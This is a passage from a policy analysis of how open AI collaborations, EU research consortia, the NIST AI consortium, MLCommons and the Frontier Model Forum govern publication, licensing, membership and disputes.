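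- A serious violation leads to a temporary ban from the community.
- A pattern of violations, or harassment of an individual, leads to a permanent ban.

Leaders can also delete comments and reject code. Complaints go to the chairs, and the code provides no appeal.

BigScience's code of conduct covers how people treat each other. Its examples of misconduct are harassment, insults and publishing someone's private details. A catch-all clause covers other unprofessional conduct, but the code doesn't mention leaked drafts or premature announcements. A permanent ban would also have had little effect on a researcher who only wanted the results, since a banned member could still download BLOOM like anyone else.

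BigCode's code of conduct probably had the same four steps. The AI Alliance, a group of organisations that support open AI projects, adapted its own code from BigCode's, and that version also ends in a permanent ban. Neither Akiki and colleagues nor Hughes and colleagues report a complaint or a ban in their projects. There may have been none, or the chairs may have kept them private because BigScience's code required them to protect anyone who reported an incident.

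### How responsible-AI licences pass duties to users

Internal rules could not prevent misuse of an openly released model, because most of the people able to misuse it would never have been members of the collaboration. The collaborations turned to responsible-AI licences, which let anyone use a model free of charge but forbid a list of uses. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, the organiser yjernite describes this approach as the product of several conversations among participants about combining openness with responsibility. BigCode, for example, prohibited generating malware, software designed to do damage.

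The BLOOM licence, published in May 2022 (BigScience, 2022), passes its restrictions on through a chain of agreements. Every contributor gives the user permanent permission to copy, change and distribute the model. In exchange, the user agrees to avoid the forbidden uses and to impose the same restrictions on anyone else who uses the model or a version derived from it. If a software firm turns BLOOM into a chatbot and supplies it to a bank, the firm must bind the bank to the restrictions, and the bank must bind its own users, even though neither has dealt with BigScience.

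BigScience also reserved the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", uses that break the licence, and asked users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. It made no claim to the text the model produces and held users accountable for that text.

StarCoder's licence also requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include a model card, a description of the model's properties and limits, that is at least as good as the original. In the text reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, the licence grants permission only on condition that the user complies with its restrictions. Presumably this is meant to ensure that someone who uses the model to write malware loses that permission, so the owner can sue for infringement as well as breach of contract.

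In August 2022, BigScience (2022) issued a general version for other kinds of models, such as image generators, which let developers outside the project adopt the restrictions.

### Why the licences are hard to enforce

It is unclear who could sue to enforce the licence. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, imagines that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and a third party misuses the improved version. By default, only the owner of the intellectual property can sue for infringement, and that could be the original contributors or the company that improved the model, depending on the details. Mitchell compares this with a lawsuit over Vizio televisions, in which the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that had bought some of the sets, argued that buyers could enforce an open-source licence they were not party to. If courts accepted similar reasoning for AI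 licences, more people could enforce them, but a model's creators cannot count on that.

BLOOM's licence would also be hard to enforce because it names "the participants of BigScience" as the licensor, and they had no company or foundation to act for them. Before anyone could sue, some of these participants would have to establish what they owned, agree to act and find the money.

They would also have to learn of the violation. A user can run downloaded weights on a private computer, where nobody else sees the questions or the answers. The licensor's right to restrict use remotely has little practical effect there.

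An explanatory page on the general version, *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, leaves the decision to enforce to each model's owner. It argues that the restrictions deter misuse even if nobody enforces them, because the owner always could, but concedes that this might not be enough in some cases. The argument is plausible for a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but much less so for someone who writes malware and is already breaking the law. *Licensing Machine Learning models*, a chapter in The Turing Way, a handbook for researchers, says that enforcement mechanisms for such licences are still under development and looks to open-source organisations for guidance.

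### What a member loses by leaving

A BigCode member who disagrees with the steering committee can take the code, the data and the model, and carry on alone or with a competitor. They need no one's consent, so hardly any independent work could count as unauthorised. According to ServiceNow's *BigCode, from research to product*, the company adapted three StarCoder models for its own commercial software while still helping to lead the project. VMware, another software company, trained StarCoder on its preferred coding style. BigScience encouraged members to pursue work that did not contribute to BLOOM, and its groups on biomedical data and historical texts became separate projects.

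In BigScience and BigCode, the leaders' influence rests on computing power, credit and the project's name. LIGO's rules, by contrast, bar departing members from continuing to use unpublished data.

Computing power is the strongest of these. Training the base version of StarCoder took 320,256 processor-hours, or about 26 days on all 512 processors. Few volunteers could have paid for that, so whoever controlled the cluster decided which model was trained. This power over a model ends when its weights are public, but it returns with the next training run, because a former member who can adapt the old model cheaply may still be unable to train a new one from scratch.

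Credit matters most to academics, who can show a hiring committee a paper more easily than contributions to a chat discussion. Without a written rule on authorship, a contributor left off a paper would have had nothing to cite in an appeal.

Both groups explicitly withheld only one asset, the project's name. BLOOM's licence lets users build almost anything that is lawful and not on its list of forbidden uses, but gives them no right to use the licensors' trade names or logos or to suggest their endorsement. Similarly, BigCode keeps restrictively licensed code outside its own repository, so contributors can work as they like without the result looking like BigCode's.

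These measures do little to constrain the organisations that supply the computers. A volunteer excluded from BigCode would have lost the chance to work on the next model, but Hugging Face or ServiceNow could have left and trained one on its own cluster. The two companies had to rely on their unpublished agreement and on their need for each other's staff and reputation.

### How typical the two projects are

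In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) studied how such projects usually work by interviewing 17 developers from 14 projects that had released language models. They began with the 250 most downloaded models in a filtered list from Hugging Face and looked for active ones whose developers would talk to them. This selection included no community-run projects, so they added some they already knew of. Eleven of the 17 interviewees came from outside the initial list. Interviews typically lasted between 30 and 60 minutes, and a second researcher reviewed the coding of each transcript.

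This kind of sample shows a range of practices but not how common each one is. The study's 14 projects include BigScience but not BigCode. One of the four authors also works for Hugging Face, which ran BigScience and has another project in the study.

BigScience let outsiders in unusually early. Most developers of open models train first and invite others afterwards. Some companies in the study treated their training methods as trade secrets, and even groups without that motive had trouble sharing the work. A developer at the SpeakLeash Foundation, which builds Polish models, said its internal team did most of the training because few people in Poland had the expertise. EleutherAI, a grassroots research group, published its training software but rarely received outside contributions. Developers collaborated with outsiders even less between initial training and release, although Hugging Face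 gave an unfinished model to a few start-ups for testing.

Collaboration broadened after release, mostly among people who had no contact with each other. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published a dataset for refining models, and within three months outside developers had used it to refine more than 130. A typical open project therefore makes its important decisions about publication rules before most of its contributors arrive.

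BigScience is typical in its access to computing power. Interviewees described this access as one of the main obstacles, and SpeakLeash, like BigScience, relied on a public supercomputing centre. Governance ranged from control by one company to loose grassroots networks, with BigScience near the loose end. BigCode would probably fall in between, since its steering committee made the final decisions but hundreds of outside researchers could join before the main model existed.

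The interviews also include a case where a licence kept someone out. Meta required people to apply for its Llama models, and a developer at the Chinese company Ant Group said he could not apply because his identity documents showed that he lived in mainland China. Approving each user before the download gave Meta far more control than BigScience had, but here it excluded someone because of where he lived, with no suggestion of misuse.

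### The present state of the projects, and the AI Alliance

BigScience's organised work ended with a workshop in May 2022, and BLOOM came out that July. Some groups carried on, and the project led to BigCode, to BigLAM, a collaboration with libraries and archives, and to a European-funded consortium on models that combine speech and text. In 2024, BigCode released its second generation of models, StarCoder2, with the chipmaker NVIDIA. By then BigCode had more than 1,200 members, according to ServiceNow, and its website still takes applications.

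The AI Alliance, whose code of conduct came from BigCode, supports many projects at once and deliberately governs them lightly. Under its governance rules, a charity handles research and education, and a linked non-profit trade association handles lobbying and commercial standards. Their boards handle money and legal matters and approve which projects join or leave, while project leaders make the daily decisions. The Alliance runs some projects itself. Member organisations run others and may receive help with publicity, testing or community management.

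Every project must disclose who leads it, how it makes decisions, and where its code, data and funding come from. Contributors keep ownership of what they contribute and license it to everyone. Models that the Alliance runs normally carry the Apache licence, which, unlike the BigScience and BigCode licences, has no list of forbidden uses. A project can ask the boards for an exception if it has a specific safety concern, and members' own models may use responsible-AI licences.

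The Alliance avoids confidentiality disputes by telling participants not to bring confidential information into any project, partly because exchanges between competitors could break competition law. It encourages them to release unfinished work early and often. It also expressly allows independent work, stating that taking part does not limit anyone's "ability to engage in similar activities with others".

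If a member's project breaks the requirements, the Alliance can end its support or organise a remedy. It wants the "simplest, lowest friction remedy possible". The boards or their delegates must approve the remedy, but the rules include no scale of penalties. Because the member keeps control of the project, the Alliance's most reliable option is to stop promoting it.

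## Publicly backed consortia: the European model contract and the NIST consortium

BigScience had no contract among its members, and the companies behind BigCode kept theirs private. Governments usually want a written agreement before they support a consortium. In the European Union, the members of a research project sign one contract with the funder and another with each other. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, runs a consortium on measuring AI systems. Each member organisation signs an agreement with NIST.

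### Two contracts for one European project

The European Commission's *General Model Grant Agreement for the Horizon Europe Programme* (2024) is the standard funding contract for Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. It sets the terms between the EU and the organisations that receive the money. The consortium agreement is a separate contract among those organisations. Most EU research projects must have one, according to the Czech Academy of Sciences' *DESCA Model Consortium Agreement updated* (2026).

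Partners usually adapt this second contract from DESCA (Development of a Simplified Consortium Agreement), which BayFOR's *DESCA 2.1 released* (2026) calls the de facto standard for EU-funded projects. Two large German research organisations, Fraunhofer and the Helmholtz Association, coordinated the group that drafted the latest version. The group also included associations of universities and research institutes, so many of the drafters represent the kinds of organisation that sign these contracts. Even simplified, DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024) runs to 95 pages with its explanatory notes, and the drafters warn users that they still need their own legal advice.

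A given consortium's terms may differ from the latest model text. DESCA 2.1 came out in March 2026, but the *GCI Consortium Agreement* (2026), which is dated 2 April and appears in the Czech government's register of contracts, is based on version 2.0. Partners can also change the model before they sign it.

The consortium agreement and the grant agreement depend on each other. The *GCI Consortium Agreement* uses terms defined in its own text, in the EU regulation on Horizon Europe or in the grant agreement. The partners' joint plan is the project description and budget annexed to the grant agreement, including any later amendments, so partners who want to drop a task or move money between themselves may also have to amend the grant agreement.

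### When one partner objects to another's paper

Horizon Europe's rules, as described in *Communication, Dissemination, Open Science and Visibility* (2022), require partners to make their results public as soon as feasible, subject to the protection of intellectual property, security rules and legitimate interests. A partner that plans to publish must give the others at least 15 days' notice, with sufficient information about the results. Any of them may object within 15 days of receiving the notice, but must show that publication would significantly harm its legitimate interests in relation to its results or its background, meaning the knowledge, data or software it brought to the project.

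These periods are defaults, and partners may agree on others. The previous programme, Horizon 2020, had longer defaults of 45 days' notice and 30 days to object.

Suppose a university, a software company and a computing centre are training a language model together on the default terms. On 2 November 2026 the university notifies the others of a paper about how they selected the training text. The company sees that the paper will describe, rule by rule, a filtering program that it owned before the project and sells to customers. The periods run as follows:

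| | Horizon Europe default | Horizon 2020 default |
|---|---|---|
| University gives notice | 2 November | 2 November |
| Last day to object | 17 November | 2 December |
| First day to publish if nobody objects | 17 November | 17 December |

The company objects on 12 November. It points to the pages that disclose its rules and explains that customers would no longer need to buy the program. That is a plausible case of significant harm to its background. The objection would be much weaker if the paper only named the program, or if the company only disliked the model's scores.

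The duty to publish is subject to legitimate interests, so the university should not publish those pages unchanged on 17 November. It could report what the filter achieved without listing the rules, or wait while the company applies for a patent. If the company had first objected on 18 November, it would have missed the deadline, but it might still have a claim if the paper disclosed something the university had promised to keep confidential.

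The shorter periods suit machine learning, where a group that waits six weeks can miss a conference deadline. But they leave no time between the deadline for objections and the earliest publication date. Under the Horizon Europe defaults, the university could post its paper on the morning of 17 November and receive a valid objection that afternoon. Horizon 2020 left 15 days between the two dates, when partners could at least begin to negotiate.

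They may also disagree about whether the harm is significant. The university would say that competitors could work out the filtering rules anyway, and the company would deny it. Their consortium agreement should name someone to decide, preferably by a set deadline, because otherwise a partner that wants a delay can get one by prolonging the argument.

This procedure only gives a partner a chance to protect its own interests. It does not test whether a result is valid, as LIGO's internal review does. A short description of the results may be enough for a partner to protect its interests, but a colleague could not use it to find an error in the analysis.

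The procedure also works poorly for dangerous findings. If the university's paper explained how to remove a model's safeguards, the computing centre might think publication reckless. But to object, the centre would have to show harm to its own legitimate interests in its results or background, and a risk to the public does not obviously qualify. Security rules can restrict a publication separately. Where none applies, a partner with safety concerns has to rely on persuasion, unless the consortium's agreement adds another ground for objection.

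### From breach to "defaulting party"

If the university published over a valid objection, it would break its obligations, but that alone would not make it a "defaulting party". The *GCI Consortium Agreement* defines that term by reference to a decision of the General Assembly, where the partners are represented. The other partners therefore have to act against one they may still be working with every day.

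This is awkward in a small consortium. In the example, the company accuses the university, so the computing centre is the only partner without a direct interest in the dispute. A consortium of 20 has more neutral members, but most of them may know little about the dispute and not want to get involved.

Removing a partner would also disrupt the project. Somebody else would have to take over the university's tasks in the project description and its share of the budget, and the others may have invited it for its expertise. The paper would remain public anyway. Removal therefore seems more realistic for a partner that has stopped doing its work than for one that has published too soon.

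### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM is a project to build a family of large multilingual language models in Europe for commercial, industrial and public services. It brings together 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres from EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates it, and AMD Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory owned by the chipmaker AMD, is co-leader. ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley* put the project's budget at €37.4 million, an average of less than €2 million per partner.

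Besides Silo AI, the companies include Aleph Alpha and Ellamind from Germany, LightOn from France and Prompsit from Spain, according to All Global News' *Open Source LLMs and Europe's Digital Sovereignty*. Mistral, the best-known European developer of language models, is not a partner.

The partners have promised "transparent and compliant open-source models". They must have faced questions that this promise about the models does not settle: when one of them may write about an unfinished model, whether they will release the results of failed experiments, and how much a company must disclose about tools it brought to the project.

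OpenEuroLLM does not appear to have published its consortium agreement. Its EU funding comes from the Digital Europe Programme, which is separate from Horizon Europe, so the 15-day periods may not apply to it. The European Commission's *Annotated Grant Agreement* (2025) explains contract terms across EU programmes, but each programme can add its own. The partners' agreement probably resembles DESCA, since many European consortia use similar agreements, but they may have changed the clauses that matter most to a company.

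ELLIS Tübingen, a German research institute, leads the project's evaluation work and develops transparent methods for testing multilingual models. Disagreements over publication could arise if it has to report that a model other partners helped build performs badly. Under a rule like Horizon Europe's, those partners could not object solely because the findings were embarrassing.

An OpenEuroLLM partner would lose more by leaving than a BigCode volunteer did, because the partner has a funded role in the project. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) lists access to high-performance computing among the project's main needs. A university that left would have to find funding and computing elsewhere. Because the project is open, companies that never joined, such as Mistral, will still be able to study the models without accepting any duties to the consortium.

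### The NIST consortium and its changing aims

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023. Companies, universities and other organisations in the consortium would help the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, develop guidelines and measurement standards. The first list of members (NIST, 2024), published in February 2024, included Amazon, Apple and Anthropic, as well as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and a technology institute run by the American trade union federation. The consortium began with about 200 members and grew to more than 280.

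Each member of the NIST consortium signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST rather than a common charter. American federal laboratories use this type of contract for joint research with outside organisations. Members contribute expertise, data, models, products or meeting space.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* reports that representatives met in person for the first time to review the work of 2024 and set research priorities for 2025. By the spring of 2025, under a new U.S. president, NIST had changed its instructions to consortium researchers. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, describes the changes based on a press report. The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to identify bias and discrimination in model outputs, while the new one instructed them to prioritize "reducing ideological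 bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". NIST also removed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the list of skills it expected from members.

Smith directs a programme on responsible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and strongly opposes the changes, but later NIST documents are consistent with Smith's account. The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In May 2026 the consortium also dropped "safety" from its name and became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST said it would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting the use of AI technology developed in the United States. Foreign organisations may still apply, although a European company might hesitate to help promote American technology.

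The terminology has since changed again. By 20 October 2026, the page on which NIST invites applications described the purpose as measurement techniques "to promote the development of super intelligence (SI)", where the May version had referred to AI. This is probably a change of label. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government has adopted the new term in place of "artificial intelligence". The application form on the same page still asks what "AI expertise" an organisation would bring. Safety, fairness and responsible AI have not returned to the list of expected skills, which does include governance, security vulnerabilities and explaining how systems reach their outputs.

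The planned work has changed less than the new name suggests. Of the six task groups that NIST announced in May, one will develop tools to assess AI's risks and impacts. Another will work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and vulnerability to attack. A third restarts the old consortium's group on chemical and biological security. The other three cover testing standards, evaluation methods and documentation. Someone who joined in 2024 to study how a model might help to make a weapon could find much the same work now. A fairness specialist would have more difficulty finding similar work, although one group still has "bias" in its title.

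### What the amended agreement demands

NIST sent existing members a draft amendment to their agreements. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, updated in July 2026, explain some of its effects. The strictest rule limits what members may say publicly about the consortium to the contents of a prescribed paragraph. That paragraph names the member, describes the consortium's purpose, and states that NIST neither evaluates commercial products under the consortium nor endorses any product. NIST promises "appropriate action" against members who say more, but does not specify what action.

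Members may share information about NIST's AI work on social media if NIST has already published it. If they plan an outside publication, such as a newspaper opinion piece, they should send the draft to NIST staff, who will arrange for the public affairs office to review and clear it.

The prescribed paragraph is easy to justify because it stops a company from using its membership to imply that the government has approved its product. It is harder to see why preventing this requires NIST to clear a whole opinion piece. The FAQs also leave it unclear whether the procedure covers only articles about the consortium. If it is broader, a member might have to submit any article on AI policy, which would be an unusual duty for a university.

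This procedure gives authors little protection compared with the European rule. The FAQs set no deadline for NIST's answer, list no grounds for refusal, and include no rule that silence means consent. Under the European rule, a partner who objects must do so by a set deadline and show a specified kind of harm.

The FAQs contain no comparable rule for scientific papers and no restriction on research that members do elsewhere. An exclusivity clause would be surprising, because many members are competitors with their own AI research. NIST will not treat anything in letters of interest as proprietary, so applicants should leave proprietary information out of them. NIST shows its template agreement only to applicants who qualify, so an organisation cannot read the full terms before applying.

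NIST also controls which people take part. Members must be organisations, and each member's agreement must name every person who contributes through it, even informally or briefly. A newcomer cannot start until NIST returns a signed amendment. These rules make a leak easier to trace than in BigScience, with its open registration, but a researcher cannot get help from a colleague who is not yet listed.

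### Whether members can trust an agenda that the government controls

NIST cannot change a signed agreement without the other party's signature, but in practice a member has little bargaining power. The May announcement said that existing members "must sign" the amendment, while the formal notice from NIST (2026) said that they "may be asked" to sign one. Neither document offers a way to stay on the old terms.

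A member that refuses would lose a chance to influence how others measure AI. The testing group, for instance, will write early drafts of standards and submit them to the private organisations that formally adopt them. Once adopted, the standards could affect how customers judge a company's products. A large developer probably has other ways to influence standards, but a small non-profit may have few, so it has more reason to accept aims it dislikes.

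The government can reply that public agencies ought to work this way, because voters elected a president with different priorities and NIST has to follow the law and the administration's policy. In the notice, NIST cites a 2020 act of Congress, a 2025 executive order and the administration's AI Action Plan. It also warns applicants that activities may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities", so anyone who joins now has been told. The founding members, however, joined a consortium with "safety" in its name, and some had probably assigned staff to it for that reason. They now know that a change of government can redirect their contribution, and they might reasonably commit less next time.

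It is hard to tell whether this has happened because NIST's announcement and FAQs don't give the number of members that have signed the amendment or left. Outsiders also knew little about the consortium's work before the change. FedScoop noted in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* that the agency had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST now promises members, but not the public, a complete list of activities with their goals and outcomes. In its FAQs, NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that they had slowed or stopped.

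The limits on public statements make members' trust even harder to judge. A member that mentions its participation must repeat that the consortium exists "to promote innovative and secure development and use of AI" and may not add that it preferred the original aims. NIST can cite a long list of participants as a sign of support, while members with doubts can express them only in private or by leaving.

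European partners have somewhat better protection against a change of agenda. Their plan and budget are attached to a funding contract, so a funder that wanted different research would normally have to amend the contract or wait for the next call for proposals. The EU does change its rules, but when it cut the notice period from 45 days to 15, it did so as part of a new programme. The process is slow, however. The call that led to OpenEuroLLM opened in February 2024 and the project started a year later, and a plan for training a language model can become outdated before the contract is signed.

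## MLCommons: peer review and penalties in a benchmarking consortium

Unlike NIST, MLCommons has published a list of penalties for breaking its rules on public statements. MLCommons is an industry consortium that tests the performance of AI hardware and software, and it requires competitors to inspect each other's results before anyone may announce them. Its best-known tests are the MLPerf benchmarks, which began in 2018. Some measure how long a computer system takes to train a model to a set quality. Others measure inference, which means running a trained model, for example by counting the queries a system answers per second.

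Good scores help sell chips and servers, so companies have a reason to exaggerate their own and to catch rivals doing the same. AMD, Google and NVIDIA, which all design AI chips, were among the 24 organisations that submitted results to the June 2026 training round (MLCommons, 2026). The consortium then had more than 125 members and affiliates.

### Who may take part

MLCommons charges companies with 500 or more employees $90,000 a year, plus a joining fee of the same amount, according to its *Get Involved*, which also announced a fee increase starting in June 2025. Smaller companies pay a fifth of that, and academics join free. Companies and academics can vote, but non-profit and government organisations join as observers without a vote. Affiliates may listen in open working groups but may not submit results. Representatives of voting members can also chair working groups and stand for the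 board, according to *Join Our Community*.

The companies that take the tests also help write them. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026) credits people from NVIDIA and Krai with creating a text-to-video test, and people from Dell and AMD with another. An advisory board normally has to approve a proposed test, which gives outsiders a chance to object if the test favours its authors. However, some working groups may replace the board's approval with their own consensus.

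### Entering a result

Under MLCommons' submission rules of May 2024, a chip company that wants to enter a new server in the inference tests must register and start attending meetings at least eight weeks before the deadline. It must also agree to license its code on terms compatible with Apache 2.0.

The company then chooses the closed or open division. In the closed division, everyone runs the same model in an equivalent way, so differences in score come from the hardware and software. The open division allows other methods. The rules must define "equivalent" carefully because shortcuts can raise scores substantially. AIwire (2025) reported that the median score on one language-model test had doubled in a year, partly because more systems could calculate with four-bit numbers. These need less memory and computation than longer numbers but can make a model less accurate, so entries must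 also meet an accuracy target.

An entry must describe the system's processors, memory and software, and include the logs and enough code for others to reproduce the result. If the company labels the system "available", customers must be able to buy or rent it, and at least one must already have done so. A company can submit a product that is not yet on sale as a "preview" and temporarily keep some of the code private.

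Companies upload their entries in encrypted form, so nobody can see a rival's score and adjust to it before the deadline. In MLCommons' sample timetable, a summary of all results goes out half an hour after the deadline. An automatic checker looks for missing or invalid material, but MLCommons' *Submission Guidelines* say that passing only qualifies an entry for review. The company must still answer questions and fix problems.

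### How competitors review it

Every submitter must review at least one other entry. MLCommons ranks the entries by number of results and pairs neighbours on the list, so the largest submitters tend to review each other. During the review period, all submitters can inspect all the code and results, which are hidden from the public.

In one test of the language model DeepSeek-R1, a reviewer might look for violations of the rules on speculative decoding, in which a small predictor guesses the next few words and the full model checks the guesses. MLCommons (2026) allows companies to use this technique in the test. Better guesses produce faster answers, so a company could raise its score by giving the predictor extra training. MLCommons prohibits this, as well as compressing the predictor's weights.

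If an engineer at a rival company finds code that retrains the predictor, her company has until the end of the first week of review to file an objection. The objection must name the company and cite the lines of code and the rule they break. Other companies can add their names, and any company can remove its own. If no names remain at the deadline, the objection lapses.

The accused company can admit the problem and start on a fix. Otherwise the question goes to a review committee of working-group chairs, MLCommons officials and a representative of each submitter. The committee tries to reach what MLCommons calls "grudging consensus". If that fails, the submitters vote openly, one vote per organisation, and the accused company votes too. MLCommons defends this arrangement as practical because the accused company's competitors also sit on the committee, so the interests should balance. Officials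 and chairs who have no entry in the round vote only to break a tie. If none of them can break it, a random number generator decides.

Voting power may be less evenly spread than one vote per organisation suggests. A parent company and its subsidiaries share a vote, but a chipmaker and the independent firms that build servers around its chips do not. AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* describes results from the company's partners as well as its own in the inference round of September 2026. Such partners have a common interest in how the committee treats the chip, although nothing obliges them to vote together.

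When the committee upholds an objection, the company must fix its code. If the objector is still dissatisfied, the committee can accept the fix or ask the company to move the result to the open division or withdraw it. The committee can also waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't affect the ranking, if the company fixes it next time. Submitters can override the rules by a two-thirds vote, for instance to exclude an entry they judge deceptive. This gives a company's competitors a great deal of power, and the only stated limit is that they must use it in the interest of fair and useful results.

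A company can withdraw any of its results until the Wednesday of the third week of review. By then it has known its rivals' scores for nearly three weeks, and MLCommons does not require a reason. A company could remove the results that compare badly and publish the rest. Readers of the final table can trust the scores more than those in an advertisement, but they can't tell whether a missing product performed badly or was never entered.

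MLCommons publishes all the remaining results at the same time, after an embargo during which companies may brief journalists. The code becomes public too. The committee's deliberations and votes stay confidential. Its decisions set no precedent, so members who want a decision to apply to later cases must change the written rules.

### Audits and later objections

Reviewers cannot tell from reading code whether a company ran it on the machine it described, so MLCommons audits some systems. Audit results are due during the first week of review, before publication.

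*MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) describes the audit procedure. The auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement and connects to the machine remotely, or directs the company's staff over a shared screen. After checking the hardware and software against the entry, the auditor chooses tests and has the company run them again. This takes at least four hours and can take several days. The new scores should be reasonably close to the submitted ones, and MLPerf conventionally treats a difference of 2% as material.

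The auditor can also look for tricks that a simple rerun would not reveal, such as storing the answers to the test questions instead of computing them. To detect this, the auditor can ask the company to damage the model slightly, for example by removing a layer. A system that computes its answers should then give bad ones at about the same speed. If the answers stay accurate, they were probably stored. The company must also make a reasonable effort to show that its software can speed up other models, because software tuned only to the test would mislead customers.

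After publication, any MLCommons member can object to a rule breach in a result if correcting the breach would reduce performance by more than 5%. At least four working-group chairs screen the objection. If they think it has merit, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest, who writes a short confidential report that includes the submitter's response. This neutral investigator replaces the balance of interests that MLCommons relies on before publication. The procedure doesn't specify a penalty.

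### What companies may claim

MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* (November 2025) allow a company to call its result "verified" or "official" if the result has passed review. The company must name the submitter, the system and the version of the test, and add a footnote that lets readers find the result.

Anyone who runs an MLPerf test without submitting the result for review must mark each score "unverified" and state that MLCommons has not verified it. They must also wait until two weeks after the official publication date for that version of the test, while submitters may publish on that date. The delay gives companies a commercial reason to accept review, because unreviewed scores come out when they are no longer news.

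Other rules prevent misleading comparisons. A company may compare an MLPerf score only with another MLPerf score from a compatible version of the same test, and it must point out differences such as the number of chips. A submitter that advertises performance per watt must use the power that the whole system drew in an official measurement, not the chip's rated power, which leaves out the rest of the machine.

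These rules apply even to companies that never joined, because MLCommons owns the MLPerf trademark and permits its use only on these terms. BigScience and BigCode also kept control of their names, but their members could use the models without using the names. A benchmark score depends much more on the benchmark's name, since buyers can't interpret a number without knowing which test produced it.

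### Reporting a violation

Anyone, including a non-member, can report a misleading claim by emailing MLCommons' executive director and the chairs of the relevant working group. If they confirm the violation, they ask the company to correct it. If they and the company can't agree on a remedy, the working group can settle it by vote. The company must take the material down within three business days of hearing from MLCommons. A slower deadline would achieve little, because an advertisement might have most of its effect in the few days around a product launch.

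The possible remedies depend on the degree of the violation:

- MLCommons can ask the company to correct a blog post, paper or other publication.
- If the company made the claim at a public event, the working group can direct it to issue a public correction.
- MLCommons can publish its own statement about the violation.
- It can bar the company from submitting results in future.
- If the company keeps breaking the rules, MLCommons may permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

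These sanctions are graduated, but MLCommons doesn't have to follow the order and can use remedies that are not on the list. None of the listed sanctions is a fine, but a public statement that a hardware company misrepresented a score may be worse for it than a modest fine, because competitors' sales staff can show the statement to customers.

There is some evidence that MLCommons corrects its record. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* reports that published results are "sometimes modified or invalidated for various reasons" and links to a log of the changes. This notice names no company, so it does not document a disqualification for cheating. Some invalid results may involve no dishonesty, since MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* explains that a preview result is marked invalid if the company does not enter the finished product in time. However, the public record probably understates enforcement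 because it omits entries that companies withdraw under pressure during review.

### AILuminate and hidden prompts

AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, tests how AI models respond to hazardous requests. According to MLCommons, anyone can join the AILuminate working group, but only members and affiliates can join the groups for training and inference. Some of AILuminate's test prompts are hidden, however, unlike MLPerf's models and test data, which are open to inspection.

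The difference comes from what each benchmark measures. MLPerf measures speed, so a company that knows every question still needs a fast machine, and rivals can search its code for stored answers. MLPerf's organisers hold back only the random seeds that generate the test load, and release them a week before the deadline. But a developer that knew every safety prompt could train its model to refuse those requests and leave it unsafe on similar ones. Its score would improve, and rerunning the test would produce the same result.

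Hidden prompts make this harder, but they also remove a protection that MLPerf's submitters have. A developer with a poor safety score can't examine the prompts for mistakes or unfair wording and has to trust the people who hold them.

### Whether this would work for other research

Companies in MLPerf accept review by their rivals partly because it is reciprocal. MLCommons aims for four rounds a year, two each for training and inference, so a company that files petty objections can expect the same treatment within months. Competitors also have the expertise to find faults and a strong motive to look for them. Disclosure gives away less than it might, because the code of a finished product becomes public anyway.

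The arrangement works best when the parties can settle a dispute by running the test again. AMD publishes instructions that let anyone with the right hardware try to reproduce its April 2026 inference results. Much AI research cannot be checked this way. Few organisations could afford to repeat a frontier model's training run, and a laboratory may not give outsiders access to the weights.

Careful design can reduce the cost. MLCommons explains that one of the training tests introduced in June 2026 uses a model small enough for a single machine with eight processors and covers only a representative part of the training. A research consortium could similarly ask members who run an expensive experiment to include a smaller one that others can repeat. This would be of little use for findings that appear only in the largest models.

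If nobody can repeat the work, members could still demand logs and code, and require objectors to name the exact fault. Voting would be much riskier. Whether a company retrained a predictor is a question of fact, but whether an experiment shows that a model is deceptive depends on interpretation, and rivals could vote for whichever interpretation suited their products. Voting on compliance with the planned safety standards for frontier companies would carry the same risk wherever compliance is a matter of judgement. LIGO can't repeat a passing gravitational wave either, but its reviewers belong to the collaboration that publishes the paper, so a mistake would embarrass them too, whereas competitors would gain from each other's embarrassment. For disputes over interpretation, the neutral investigator whom MLCommons appoints after publication seems a better model than its review committee.

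## The Frontier Model Forum: sharing dangerous findings in confidence

The Frontier Model Forum is a group of rival AI companies that exchange findings about dangerous AI models in private. Each member decides what to tell the others. Companies that enter MLPerf, by contrast, must show their competitors the code behind their results, and MLCommons later makes it public. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined.

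### Membership, governance and funding

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit in the American tax category for business associations, according to its *Our mission*. It does no lobbying and much of its work is technical, so it falls between a trade association and a research consortium. Its main concerns are advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

To join, a company must be able to develop a frontier model or deploy one at scale. For membership, the Forum defines a frontier model as any general-purpose model that outperforms all those that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company applying in November 2026 would need a model better than every model already in wide use by November 2025, but it could be well behind the latest releases. The Forum chose a broad definition to admit more companies.

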